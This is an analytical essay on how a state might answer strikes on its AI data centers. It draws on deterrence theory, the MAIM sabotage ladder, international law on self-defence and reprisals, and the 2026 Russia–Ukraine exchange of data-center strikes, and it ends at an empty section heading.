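# How a state might answer a strike on its AI data centers: retaliation in kind or on other targets

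## What can a state do when its data centers are struck but its forces are intact?

An AI data center houses the specialised chips on which companies and governments train and run artificial intelligence, along with their power and cooling systems. These sites are very large and cannot move, and in 2026 they became targets in war. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, and by October Russia and Ukraine had struck each other's data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Strategists have studied for decades how states answer attacks on their ships, cities and satellites, but governments have little experience in answering attacks on AI data centers.

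Suppose that one state destroys another's largest AI training site but leaves the victim's army, navy and nuclear weapons intact. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest site operating in November 2026, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the hardware, so a total loss at New Carlisle would come to roughly $45 billion. Builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, but only with a supply of chips. Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips that it lost in October.

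The victim has lost compute, the usual shorthand for AI chips and the data centers that house them. It may also have lost ordinary cloud services such as email and payments, because "data center" can mean a building that hosts those services, a site built for AI, or a mixture. Two of the Russian sites that Ukraine hit were mixtures. Epoch AI uses "AI data center" only for one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run AI hardware. Even such a site may run many jobs at once, so destroying it would not necessarily end any particular AI project, and a country with several large sites would keep part of its compute.

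Nuclear strategists have mostly worried about a disarming first strike, which destroys the missiles, bombers and submarines the victim would use to hit back. If such a strike could work, each side has a reason to shoot first in a crisis. *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper by Mallory for the research institute RAND, describes the opposite condition, first-strike stability, as a capability to retaliate that survives the opponent's first strike. The Cold War powers maintained it by holding far more weapons than they expected to need, so that they could absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage. A state that loses only its data centers is in much the same position without buying the extra weapons, because its missiles are somewhere else. It can still retaliate and has to choose how.

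That reasoning assumes that the armed forces can do without the compute they have lost. Manzo (2012), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, pointed out that the most important effects of an attack on military computer networks are on the aircraft, ships and troops that rely on them. If an army planned its operations or chose its targets with models running at the wrecked site, the strike would partly disarm it, and its government might feel pressure to act before matters got worse. The case in which the forces really are intact is simpler and should be understood first.

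Deterrence means using threats to persuade a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained from an attack. Mallory distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to deprive the attacker of the gain, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens pain. Denial is weak here because data centers are hard to defend. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes the Gulf sites as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles, and a building that covers many acres is hard to shield. The state must therefore rely mostly on punishment. Deterrence has already failed once by the time the first site is struck, but it can still prevent further attacks, since the attacker may be considering the victim's other sites or its power grid. Mallory also cautions that an aggressor with nothing left to lose is difficult to influence. A victim that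 wants the attacks to stop therefore has to limit its retaliation, so that it can still threaten something the attacker values.

If the attacker's data centers are as vulnerable as the victim's, each state can destroy much of the other's compute but cannot protect its own. Striking first then makes neither side safer, because it destroys the other side's chips but not the missiles it will use to retaliate.

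### Five answers

Military writers divide the means of war into "domains": land, sea, air, space and, more recently, cyberspace. The choice among them matters politically as well as technically. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare it to the choice of weapons in a duel, where rivals who pick pistols must be deadly serious but rivals with rapiers can agree to stop at first blood. Manzo found that a "cross-domain" attack could mean either one in which the weapon and the target are in different domains, such as a missile fired from the ground at a satellite, or one whose intended effects occur in a different domain from its target.

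Neither meaning of "domain" separates a data center from an oil refinery. Both are on land and the same missile can reach either, yet a government that lost one and hit the other would have changed what the dispute was about. For this problem, "domain" must also cover classes of target, so cross-domain retaliation means responding against a different class of target or with a different kind of force. Under that definition, the victim has five broad options.

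1. A mirror strike, or retaliation in kind, on the attacker's own data centers. Ukraine's October strikes on the Russian company Yandex were an answer of this type.
2. A strike on other economic targets, such as refineries, ports, factories or power stations. This can also run the other way: Iran hit data centers in the Gulf after American and Israeli bombardment.
3. A strike on conventional military targets, perhaps on the very unit that carried out the attack. In 2019 Israel answered hackers with a kinetic attack, one that does physical damage with weapons, on the cyber operators of the Palestinian group Hamas. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* treats that strike as de-escalatory in its context, an ongoing conflict.
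4. A nuclear threat, which may be explicit or may take the form of a vague warning or a visible change in the readiness of the forces.
5. Restraint, or a penalty without military force. Economic sanctions, the withdrawal of diplomatic privileges and public condemnation all belong here, and so does silence, which is easier to keep if the attack was covert.

A government can combine several of these responses, for instance by imposing sanctions immediately and preparing a strike in case of a second attack. The five responses are not in strict order of severity. Cutting power to a city in winter could kill more people than sinking a patrol boat, although the first target is economic and the second military.

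Strategists describe severity with an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly serious moves that two sides might make against each other. *Back to the Brink*, a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), defines each rung as the crossing of a new threshold, and escalation as a change in one state's behaviour that at least one other state sees as crossing a threshold. A victim's reply can therefore be escalation even if the victim doesn't see it that way. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of the fighting or the class of weapon. Horizontal escalation extends the conflict to new places or targets, as when a state answers an attack at home by hitting its enemy's sites in a third country.

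Some thresholds are firebreaks, lines that both sides see and hesitate to cross. Manzo writes that during the Cold War there was a generally accepted ladder from conventional to chemical and biological to nuclear weapons. The line below nuclear use is still the clearest firebreak. *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression*, Gurantz's study of how the United States might answer attacks on its satellites, identifies two lower ones, killing people and striking a state's sovereign territory. He thinks the territorial line is easier to cross, because states take aggressive action on each other's territory fairly often. A missile that hits a data center crosses the territorial line, and also the lethal one if it kills anyone. Malicious code that spoils a training run may kill no one and leave no visible damage.

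These thresholds depend on circumstances. Manzo observes that attacks on military satellites and networks might seem normal during a conventional war but could start one during a tense peace. The same should be true of attacks on data centers. Ukraine's strikes came in the fifth year of a full-scale invasion, so they are weak evidence of how a state at peace would interpret a missile strike on its largest AI site.

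### What "in kind" can mean

Retaliation in kind can mean at least four things: the reply can match the original attack in its target, its weapon, its place or the amount of damage it does. Gurantz gives cases that match in some of these ways but not in others. When North Korea launched eight missiles into the sea east of the Korean peninsula, South Korea and the United States launched eight into the same waters, which is about as close as a reply can come. In August 1964 the United States answered reported torpedo-boat attacks on two of its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin (the second attack almost certainly never happened) with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval vessels and coastal facilities. That reply matched the target, but it used a different weapon and was far more destructive than the provocation.

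A state's reply can also match the offence more loosely. In June 1993 the United States fired missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service after a failed plot to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush. The strike differed from the plot in weapon, place and damage, but the building housed the agency behind the plot, and Colin Powell, then the country's top military officer, called it the "closest thing to the provocation". Three years later, when Iraq attacked Kurdish forces in the north, the United States bombed air defenses in the south because its allies would not let it use their bases. That reply was connected to the offence only by how quickly it followed, and France objected that the targets had nothing to do with the attack on the Kurds.

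The four senses of "in kind" can conflict when the target is compute. In one hypothetical case, a state's hackers covertly corrupt the training of a rival's most advanced AI model. The attack causes no injuries or physical damage, but the rival loses months of work. The rival identifies the culprit and fires a missile at its largest data center. The response matches the original attack in target and in place, since each attack hit its victim's home soil. The weapon is different, and the damage probably is too, because a missile destroys chips worth billions of dollars and may kill staff. The rival can therefore cite target and place to call the strike tit for tat, while the culprit can cite weapon and damage to call it a grave escalation.

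The other options have the same problem. A cyberattack in return would match the weapon and possibly the damage, but Gurantz notes that non-lethal sabotage may not be available, or may come too late to send the intended message. A financial penalty of equal cost would match only the damage. Manzo asked whether a kinetic response to a non-kinetic attack is always escalatory. He proposed no fixed rule, but he thought an attack's real-world effects should determine which responses are appropriate. That standard would allow a missile strike in response to a cyberattack that did as much harm as a missile would, but the cyberattack in the example did not.

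Two states can strike the same kind of target with the same kind of weapon and still do unequal damage. Manzo gives the example of China destroying an American satellite and the United States destroying a Chinese one in return. The exchange would look even, but if China's forces relied less on satellites, the reply would hurt China less than the attack had hurt the United States.

Data centers vary greatly in size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that one Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. A state that lost the largest site would have to hit about fourteen sites of Horinger's size to destroy an equal amount of compute. Hitting only one would fall well short of that, but hitting fourteen would look to the other side like a general campaign. Gurantz (2024), in *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence*,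 argues that in-kind retaliation is essentially a symbolic act, which communicates its purpose through its resemblance or relationship to the original attack. If he is right, the victim can often choose a response that only roughly resembles the original attack, as long as the attacker will notice the resemblance.

### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal about attacks on AI projects in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on vastly superhuman AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they present it as a shared vulnerability that adds to the nuclear one without replacing it. The standoff depends on each side being able to attack the other's projects. They write that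 above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles, and that burying them could make construction take three to five times as long. Their escalation ladder has five rungs, from lowest to highest: espionage; covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly; overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; kinetic attacks on the same targets; and broader hostilities. The top rung includes large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

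Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a scheme built around sabotaging AI projects, but even they do not expect the conflict to stay confined to data centers. They suggest that a state could threaten non-AI assets to deter a project long before it goes online.

Their ladder is also only one possible ordering. It places cyberattacks on data centers and power plants below any physical attack, while Mallory's notional nine-step path to nuclear war puts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure after the outbreak of conventional fighting. If two governments worked from these different ladders, one could see a cyberattack as a measure short of force and the other could see the same attack as a move in a war already begun.

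The MAIM ladder ranks the saboteur's moves but doesn't cover how the target state would respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war in such a standoff as high, and lists whether sabotage would prompt further escalation as an open research question.

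## Why would the victim answer by striking data centers?

A state that loses a data center and then hits one of the attacker's would be following an old habit of retaliating in kind. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described this habit in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes his chapter at length. Schelling treated war as bargaining in which both sides make threats and offers mostly through their actions. Enemies rarely negotiate the limits of their fighting in words, and each would doubt the other's promises anyway, so each has to work out from the other's actions where it means to stop.

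Schelling thought this could work only if the limits were simple and conspicuous. Both sides in the Second World War could agree on "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War the United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. An airfield on the far bank was much the same military target as one on the near bank, but a single bomb across the river would have led the Chinese to expect more the next day.

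A reprisal belongs to the same bargaining. Schelling defined it as an action that a state had been withholding, and could have kept withholding if the enemy had not broken the bargain. The enemy has to be able to tell which breach the reprisal answers, and Schelling noticed in this connection that governments tend "to keep things in the same currency". If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington would first think of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries. When Khrushchev complained in 1960 about flights by American U-2 spy planes, he hinted that Soviet rockets might hit the bases in Pakistan and Norway that the planes used. Schelling doubted that the threat was mainly meant to stop the flights physically, and compared it to a farmer's practice of tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it.

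Schelling's main example was the American raid that followed the Gulf of Tonkin reports in August 1964. Sixty-four aircraft struck five ports about twelve hours after the second report. He argued that a week's delay would have weakened the connection between the offence and the reply. A raid on airfields would have done the same, even if aircraft were the more likely threat. He added that if the Americans had kept bombing day after day, nobody could have distinguished the reprisal from an ordinary military campaign.

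Schelling argued that a reprisal shows what it is punishing more credibly than an announcement does, because statements are easy to make and officials contradict one another, while an action requires some sacrifice and proves that someone in authority ordered it. A reply that fits the offence also helps the enemy predict what its next move would bring. On this reasoning, a prompt strike on one of the attacker's data centers shows that the victim is punishing the attack on its own data center. It also suggests that the victim will spare the attacker's refineries, ports and cities as long as the attacker spares the victim's.

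Schelling allowed that the habit of replying in kind might come partly from intellectual laziness, since picking the reply that resembles the offence is an easy way to choose among a hundred options. He thought there were times to break the pattern deliberately. The Tonkin raid is weaker evidence than he believed. President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had taken up Schelling's ideas earlier in 1964 while looking for ways to step up action against North Vietnam, according to History News Network. The raid was supposed to close the incident, but by 1965 the United States was waging a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The second torpedo-boat attack almost certainly never happened, so the North Vietnamese would have struggled to understand a reply to it. Schelling conceded that the events may not have been as plain to them as they soon became to American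 senators.

Womack argues more broadly in *Contra Schelling* that Schelling relied on a Cold War assumption that power is decisive, and that coercion by a dominant state works less well now that more actors matter and issues are more entangled. Data centers illustrate this entanglement. One building may hold an American company's chips, a Gulf state's records and the software of customers in twenty countries, so a strike meant as a message to one government will also affect many others.

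### Punishment, signalling and parity

A government might hit the attacker's data centers for three different reasons, and they call for different strikes.

If the victim wants to punish the attacker, a data center is one expensive target among many. It is attractive because it concentrates so much investment in one place with few people inside, but striking a port or a refinery could hurt the attacker as much.

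The victim might strike data centers to signal a limit on what it will tolerate. For this purpose, the strike's timing and its resemblance to the original attack matter more than the damage it does, so hitting one building might be enough. A very large strike could even obscure the message.

Restoring parity means setting back the attacker's AI work so that it gains no lead from its strike. Too little damage leaves the attacker ahead. The right measure of damage is how much it slows the attacker's AI work, not how much money it costs.

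The parity motive is inferred from the logic of a technology race, and no government is known to have declared it. It resembles what Schelling called a "tactical" reply, made to avert defeat or recapture an advantage, as distinct from a "diplomatic" reply, made to punish or warn. He gave China's entry into the Korean War as an example of a tactical reply. Hendrycks and colleagues base their MAIM proposal on a similar claim, that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The same reasoning applies to a state that has fallen behind because its rival sabotaged it.

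A simplified example shows how retaliation in kind can restore parity when punishment elsewhere would not. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of compute and need six months to finish training a decisive new model. One destroys 40 of the other's units. If training time is inversely proportional to compute, the victim now needs ten months, which gives the attacker a four-month lead. If the victim burned refineries worth as much as the chips it lost, the attacker would be poorer but would still finish four months earlier. If the victim instead destroyed 40 of the attacker's units, both would need ten months and the attacker would lose its lead. Real projects would not follow this arithmetic exactly, because companies can move work between sites and progress also depends on researchers and ideas.

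This motive would hardly arise in most economic rivalries. Losing a refinery hurts a country but does not bring its rival closer to a prize that only one of them can win. A monopoly on superintelligence (vastly superhuman AI) would be such a prize, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. A government that believed this would care more about four months than about the $45 billion or so that a site like New Carlisle costs. It might strike the attacker's data centers even if it expected the attacker to absorb the expense easily.

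Restoring parity is also a second form of deterrence by denial. By striking the attacker's data centers, the victim can take away the advantage gained from the first strike, even though it can't stop that strike. An attacker that foresaw this would have little reason to strike for the sake of a lead.

Striking data centers to restore parity has two drawbacks. Both rivals fall behind any third country that still has its chips. The victim also has no obvious stopping point, because it has to estimate how much compute each side has left and will be tempted to destroy too much rather than too little. The attacker may then conclude that the victim wants a lead of its own. If the attacker began with more compute, equal losses would increase its proportional lead, so to restore the old ratio the victim would have to destroy more than it had lost, which would no longer look like a reply in kind.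 One neat strike best serves the signalling motive, but restoring parity may require a campaign of the sort that Schelling thought would blur a reprisal.

### How an attacker could blunt a mirror strike

Schelling saw a weakness in any firm habit of replying in kind. A side that expects only matching replies will choose the moves its opponent can match least well. He gave American aircraft in Vietnam as an example. A state planning to attack data centers could likewise prepare its own side for a matching reply first.

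A state could put its compute underground or spread it out. Burying a leading site is slow, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, so a rival would probably notice the work before it was finished. Spreading the chips over many ordinary sites is less conspicuous. Either precaution makes all three kinds of strike harder, especially a strike for parity, which depends on destroying a large share of the total compute.

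A trained model is a set of files, so copying it is far easier than protecting a data center, and a copy stored elsewhere survives the loss of the chips that produced it. If the attacker finished a major training run before striking, a strike on its data centers in return would slow its next model and limit how widely it could run the current one, but the attacker would keep that model. The retaliation would still be expensive for the attacker and its meaning would be clear, but it would come too late to restore parity.

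An attacker may also care little about its data centers. A state with a small AI industry loses little when one is destroyed, and if it is not in the AI race, the victim has no lead to take back from it. The attacker would still understand the strike as a signal, but would not find it very alarming. Schelling expected states in such cases to look for the nearest equivalent. A country with no aircraft carriers could not answer the arrival of American carriers by sending its own, but it might consider attacking them a fitting reply. A victim facing an attacker that cares little about its data centers might likewise target the base that launched the drones, much as Khrushchev chose the U-2 airfields.

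The attacker may have expected to lose a data center in return. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that the United States publish a "price list" of the Soviet cities it would destroy if the Soviet Union invaded particular countries. He thought the Soviets would probably destroy an American city in return, and he was willing to accept that loss. An attacker who thinks like Szilard has already decided that destroying the victim's data center is worth losing one of its own. A matching strike cannot reverse that decision, although it might discourage a second attack if the attacker would lose as much again. If the victim's aim is parity, the attacker's expectations matter less, because it loses the chips whether or not it expected the strike. They still matter if the attacker stockpiled replacements in advance.

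Slow attribution is another difficulty. Schelling thought it essential that a reply be connected to the offence, but a reply loses much of that connection if the government needs four months to establish who corrupted a training run. The culprit will also have had that time to use its lead.

The victim therefore has the most reason to strike the attacker's data centers in return when the attacker is a close competitor whose large sites are exposed and whose leading model is unfinished. Against other attackers, the victim may do better to strike a different target, if it uses force at all.

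### Self-defence and the *Oil Platforms* case

A mirror strike has to satisfy two bodies of international law, one on when a state may use force and the other on what it may attack once fighting has begun. The closest decided case on the first question is *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered two American attacks on Iranian oil installations during the Iran–Iraq war.

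On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two offshore oil installations three days later. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked two more oil complexes and destroyed two Iranian frigates in the same operation. By Iran's account, activity at those complexes stopped for about four years. The United States called both responses self-defence.

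To justify its attacks on Iran's oil platforms as self-defense, the United States had to show that Iran had attacked it and that the attacks were grave enough to count as "armed attacks" under the UN Charter. It also had to show that its response was necessary and proportional, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

On the *Sea Isle City*, the United States failed at the first step, which was to prove that Iran had fired the missile. It had no fragments of the missile, according to the full judgment of the International Court of Justice (2003). The judges did not find its satellite pictures clear enough, and they gave no weight to a Kuwaiti officer's statement made ten years after the event. Reports in shipping journals did not help either, since many reports may come from one original source. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile,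 because the burden of proof lay with the United States. A government that blamed a rival for a ruined training run might have to meet the same burden with less physical evidence, or with intelligence that it did not want to publish.

The judges then assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was behind all the incidents up to October 1987, and still found no armed attack on the United States. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the particular tanker it hit. The United States had not shown that the mines were meant specifically for its ships. One damaged vessel, the *Texaco Caribbean*, had American owners but did not fly the American flag, so the judges did not treat an attack on it as an attack on the United States.

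If the reasoning about ships also applies to buildings, a missile strike on an American-owned data center in another country is primarily an attack on the host country. The United States could still use force in collective self-defence, but the International Court of Justice held that this requires a request from the state that regards itself as the victim.

The judges also considered the nature of the target when assessing necessity and proportionality. The United States said the platforms had a military role. Iran denied it, and the judges found too little evidence of significant military activity on them. They concluded that neither the 1987 nor the 1988 attacks met the two criteria. Bekker (2003), in *U.S. attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justifiable as self defence*, reports that the court ruled by 14 votes to two that the attacks were an unlawful use of force but did not violate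 the 1955 commerce treaty under which Iran had brought the case.

None of the three motives fits easily with this test. Lawyers generally regard force used only to punish, after an attack is over, as an unlawful armed reprisal. A government would have to argue that hitting the attacker's data center was necessary to stop further attacks, which it could do if the attacker was using the site to help plan them. It would struggle to make that argument if it had chosen the site for its resemblance to the one it lost, or to prevent a rival from releasing a better model first.

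### Countermeasures and reprisals

If the original attack falls below the threshold of an armed attack, as covert sabotage might, the victim can turn to countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make a wrongdoer meet its obligations. For example, the victim might suspend its own duties under a trade agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) are not a treaty, but lawyers treat them as the standard statement of the rules. They require countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved, but the reply does not have to resemble the offence.

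Countermeasures may not involve force, so a missile strike would not qualify. They should also be temparary and reversible as far as possible, and meant to secure compliance, not to punish. It is disputed whether a cyberattack that stops a data center without breaking anything counts as force. A brief interruption might pass as reversible, but corrupting a training run and wiping out months of work would be hard to defend as reversible.

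Once the two states are at war, a third category, the belligerent reprisal, becomes relevant. It is an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating the law. This is close to Schelling's idea of a reprisal, but the legal limits are much tighter. Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to it, while the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. For states outside the treaty, customary law still requires that a reprisal be a last resort, be proportionate to the violation and end when the enemy complies. A government therefore cannot justify hitting a civilian data center merely by pointing out that the enemy hit one first.

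### When a data center is a lawful target

The victim may not need a reprisal if the attacker's data center is a military objective. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says a site qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The victim cannot assume that the site qualifies, because lawyers presume that an object is civilian until there is good reason to think otherwise.

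Microsoft reserves two of its cloud regions for the US Defense Department, and Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, told The Intercept that a data center used solely or primarily for military purposes can be targeted. Sites that military and civilian customers share are harder to classify. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague said that under the dominant view, the entire building can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action, but that even the cloud company may not know exactly what its customers are running. Russia has offered a military justification for its own strikes, and Iranian state television said that the Amazon sites Iran struck in March supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. UNIDIR found no public information showing whether the Amazon sites were contributing to military operations.

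A commercial AI training site is the hardest to classify as a military or civilian target. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up its air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic trained Claude partly at an Amazon site in Indiana. Kalpouzos thought that a facility currently training a model for use in military operations could be targetable, but that its past use would not settle the question. A government seeking parity would want to go further, and could cite the argument of Hendrycks and his co-authors that superintelligence would accelerate all military innovation to claim that any leading AI site has a military purpose. That claim is hard to reconcile with the requirement of a *definite* advantage, since nobody can know in advance what an unfinished model will do or whether an army will use it.

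Even when a data center is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a shared data center may support banks, hospitals and aid agencies. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, whose article The Intercept quotes, argue that an attacker that can destroy the servers holding military data without destroying the rest must do so. UNIDIR adds that backup capacity elsewhere does not count when lawyers assess the military advantage of destroying a particular site. A mirror strike could therefore be lawful and still achieve very little, because the state that struck first had moved the work elsewhere.

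A data center's location can make it unlawful to attack even when it is used for military purposes. A country's armed forces may rely on cloud servers in a neutral state, and UNIDIR warns that an enemy trying to cut off the service might feel compelled to strike far outside the war zone. But striking the servers there would be a use of force against the host state, which may have attacked nobody. The servers' military value does not by itself give the victim a right of self-defence against that state. Some governments claim a right to act if a host cannot or will not stop its territory from being used against them, but that claim is contested.

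Matching the first attack does not by itself make a reply lawful. Suppose the first attack destroyed a data center used only by shops, banks and universities. Destroying an identical site in the attacker's country would be unlawful for the same reason. The victim might have a lawful target if the attacker's site was guiding drones, but the drones would be what made it lawful.

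## What happened when Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers?

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the clearest case so far of a state answering attacks on its data centers by striking the enemy's. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers regularly in September 2026. Ukraine struck back in October, disabling Russia's most powerful publicly known supercomputer and cloud services that much of the country used every day. Russia still had its nuclear weapons and its conventional drones and missiles after losing those sites.

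### Russia's strikes in September

Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid long before it turned to data centers. On 23 September an attack on Kyiv damaged a data center that housed network equipment for the internet provider UTELS. The attack disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households and affected a cloud service called Fex.net, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Two days later Russia hit an office building that housed a data center of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. On 26 September Russia hit another company's data center, in a different office building. The company, Cosmonova, had to shut the site down, which interrupted several television channels' broadcasts.

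Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) records two comments on these strikes by Russia's Defense Ministry. On 26 September the ministry said that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". This is the start of a legal case, since a data center that contributes to military action can be a lawful target. The next day the ministry joked about taking the internet away from people, posting a drone picture online with the caption "Digital detox" and adding "Mandatory!" Both comments could apply to the same building, because a company that connects 100,000 homes may also carry an army's traffic. But the post makes it harder to believe that the ministry chose these sites only for their military value.

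Several of the Ukrainian data centers occupied parts of city office buildings, so strikes on them endangered people who had nothing to do with computing. On 28 September Russian strikes hit more office buildings in Kyiv and Dnipro and set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences, near an office of the telecoms company Ukrtelecom. Kyiv's mayor said the fire killed one person and injured three. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said all infrastructure would be at risk until the war ended. By 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

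### Ukraine's answer in October

President Volodymyr Zelensky had threatened to hit Russian data centers in return (Hyatt, 2026, *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*). Overnight on 8 October, Ukrainian drones struck a data center belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, at Sasovo in the Ryazan region. The strike hurt nobody, but it started a fire and the whole site shut down. That evening Yandex still did not know whether it could restore the equipment. Users reported trouble with Yandex's own services and with those of a mobile operator, a bank, a video service and Russian Railways.

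Zelensky presented the strike as retaliation in kind. He told journalists that the Russians had "been hitting our data centers and they still are", and added, "We hit back." He did not promise to answer every Russian attack in kind. At the same briefing, he said Ukraine would also respond to Russian strikes that had killed 29 people in Pryluky and more than 30 in Kramatorsk, but would never target children.

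The next target was a larger Yandex site in the Kaluga region. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) quotes Fire Point, the Ukrainian company whose drones carried out the attack, as saying that the strike disabled several of the site's modules. Fire Point also said the site was Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. The data centers the two sides struck were small by the standards of the leading AI companies. The site at New Carlisle can supply its computing hardware with roughly sixteen times as much power as the Kaluga site was designed for.

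On 11 October Ukraine hit a third Yandex data center, in the Vladimir region, about 500 kilometers from the Ukrainian border. Yandex said operations there had stopped completely. On 14 October Ukrainian drones hit a data center and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Drones attacked the Vladimir site again on 16 October, according to Hyatt. On 18 October they struck a site in St. Petersburg that served VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the dates of the strikes on all five sites.

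Ukraine's choice of target fits Schelling's advice on reprisals, but its timing and its other strikes fit less well. Schelling thought that even a week's delay would weaken a reprisal, and Ukraine's first strike came fifteen days after the attack on the UTELS equipment. Ukraine also did not isolate its reply from the rest of the war. When Fire Point announced the Kaluga strike, Ukraine's General Staff announced hits on an institute that works on missile launch complexes, a center for eliminating intercontinental missiles and a plant that makes components of cruise missile fuel. A Russian officer who saw only a list of that night's targets could have taken the data center for just another target in a bombing campaign. Zelensky publicly linked the strike to the earlier attack, but Schelling considered words weaker evidence than actions.

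The second attack on the Vladimir site is also hard to explain as a signal, because Yandex had already announced that the data center was out of service. But it could have delayed repairs or destroyed what the first strike had missed.

### Who was responding to whom?

Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centers. On 10 October it struck one belonging to the internet provider Tenet in Odesa and a facility of the bank UkrSibbank in Kyiv. Russia's Defense Ministry announced the next morning that the army had hit data centers, port facilities and ships overnight, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), a Russian state media report. On 19 October Russia destroyed a Datagroup site.

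The Russian leadership said little at first. Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 13 October that the government was discussing the attacks. The next day, Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity and asked for proposals to improve it, but he did not mention the drone strikes in the public part of the meeting.

Putin spoke about them on 15 October at a congress of business leaders, after the founder of the online retailer Wildberries raised Ukrainian attacks on the company's warehouses. He admitted that Russia probably should have anticipated those attacks, but "we thought those things wouldn't occur to them". He said the Ukrainians "shouldn't have started it". Russia had begun responding, he said, and now they were "squealing" about energy facilities and other sites, including data centers.

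The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) takes this as a warning that Russia was retaliating for the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. But Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that the context doesn't make clear whether Putin meant Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers or Russia's strikes on Ukrainian ones.

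If Putin meant the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, he was describing an exchange in kind but leaving out its first two weeks. Contrary to his account, Russia struck data centers first, hitting Kyiv's on 23, 25 and 26 September, and Ukraine did not hit Sasovo until 8 October. If he meant Russia's own strikes on Ukrainian data centers, he was presenting them as punishment for earlier Ukrainian attacks on warehouses and other economic targets. The whole exchange would then have grown out of cross-domain retaliation, in which Russia answered the loss of one kind of asset by destroying another.

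The second reading fits the wording better, because he accused the Ukrainians of "squealing" about data centers. But it does not match the Defense Ministry's explanation in September, which was that the sites handled military intelligence. The ministry did not call the strikes a reply to anything.

Under either reading, Putin's remarks expose a weakness in retaliation in kind. Schelling's scheme requires the enemy to understand which breach a reprisal is responding to. In Zelensky's account, which covered only data centers, Russia struck first and Ukraine struck back. Putin grouped data centers with warehouses and energy, and in his account Ukraine had struck first. A leader who believes he is already retaliating will see a matching strike as a new offence rather than the end of the matter.

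### What Russia lost

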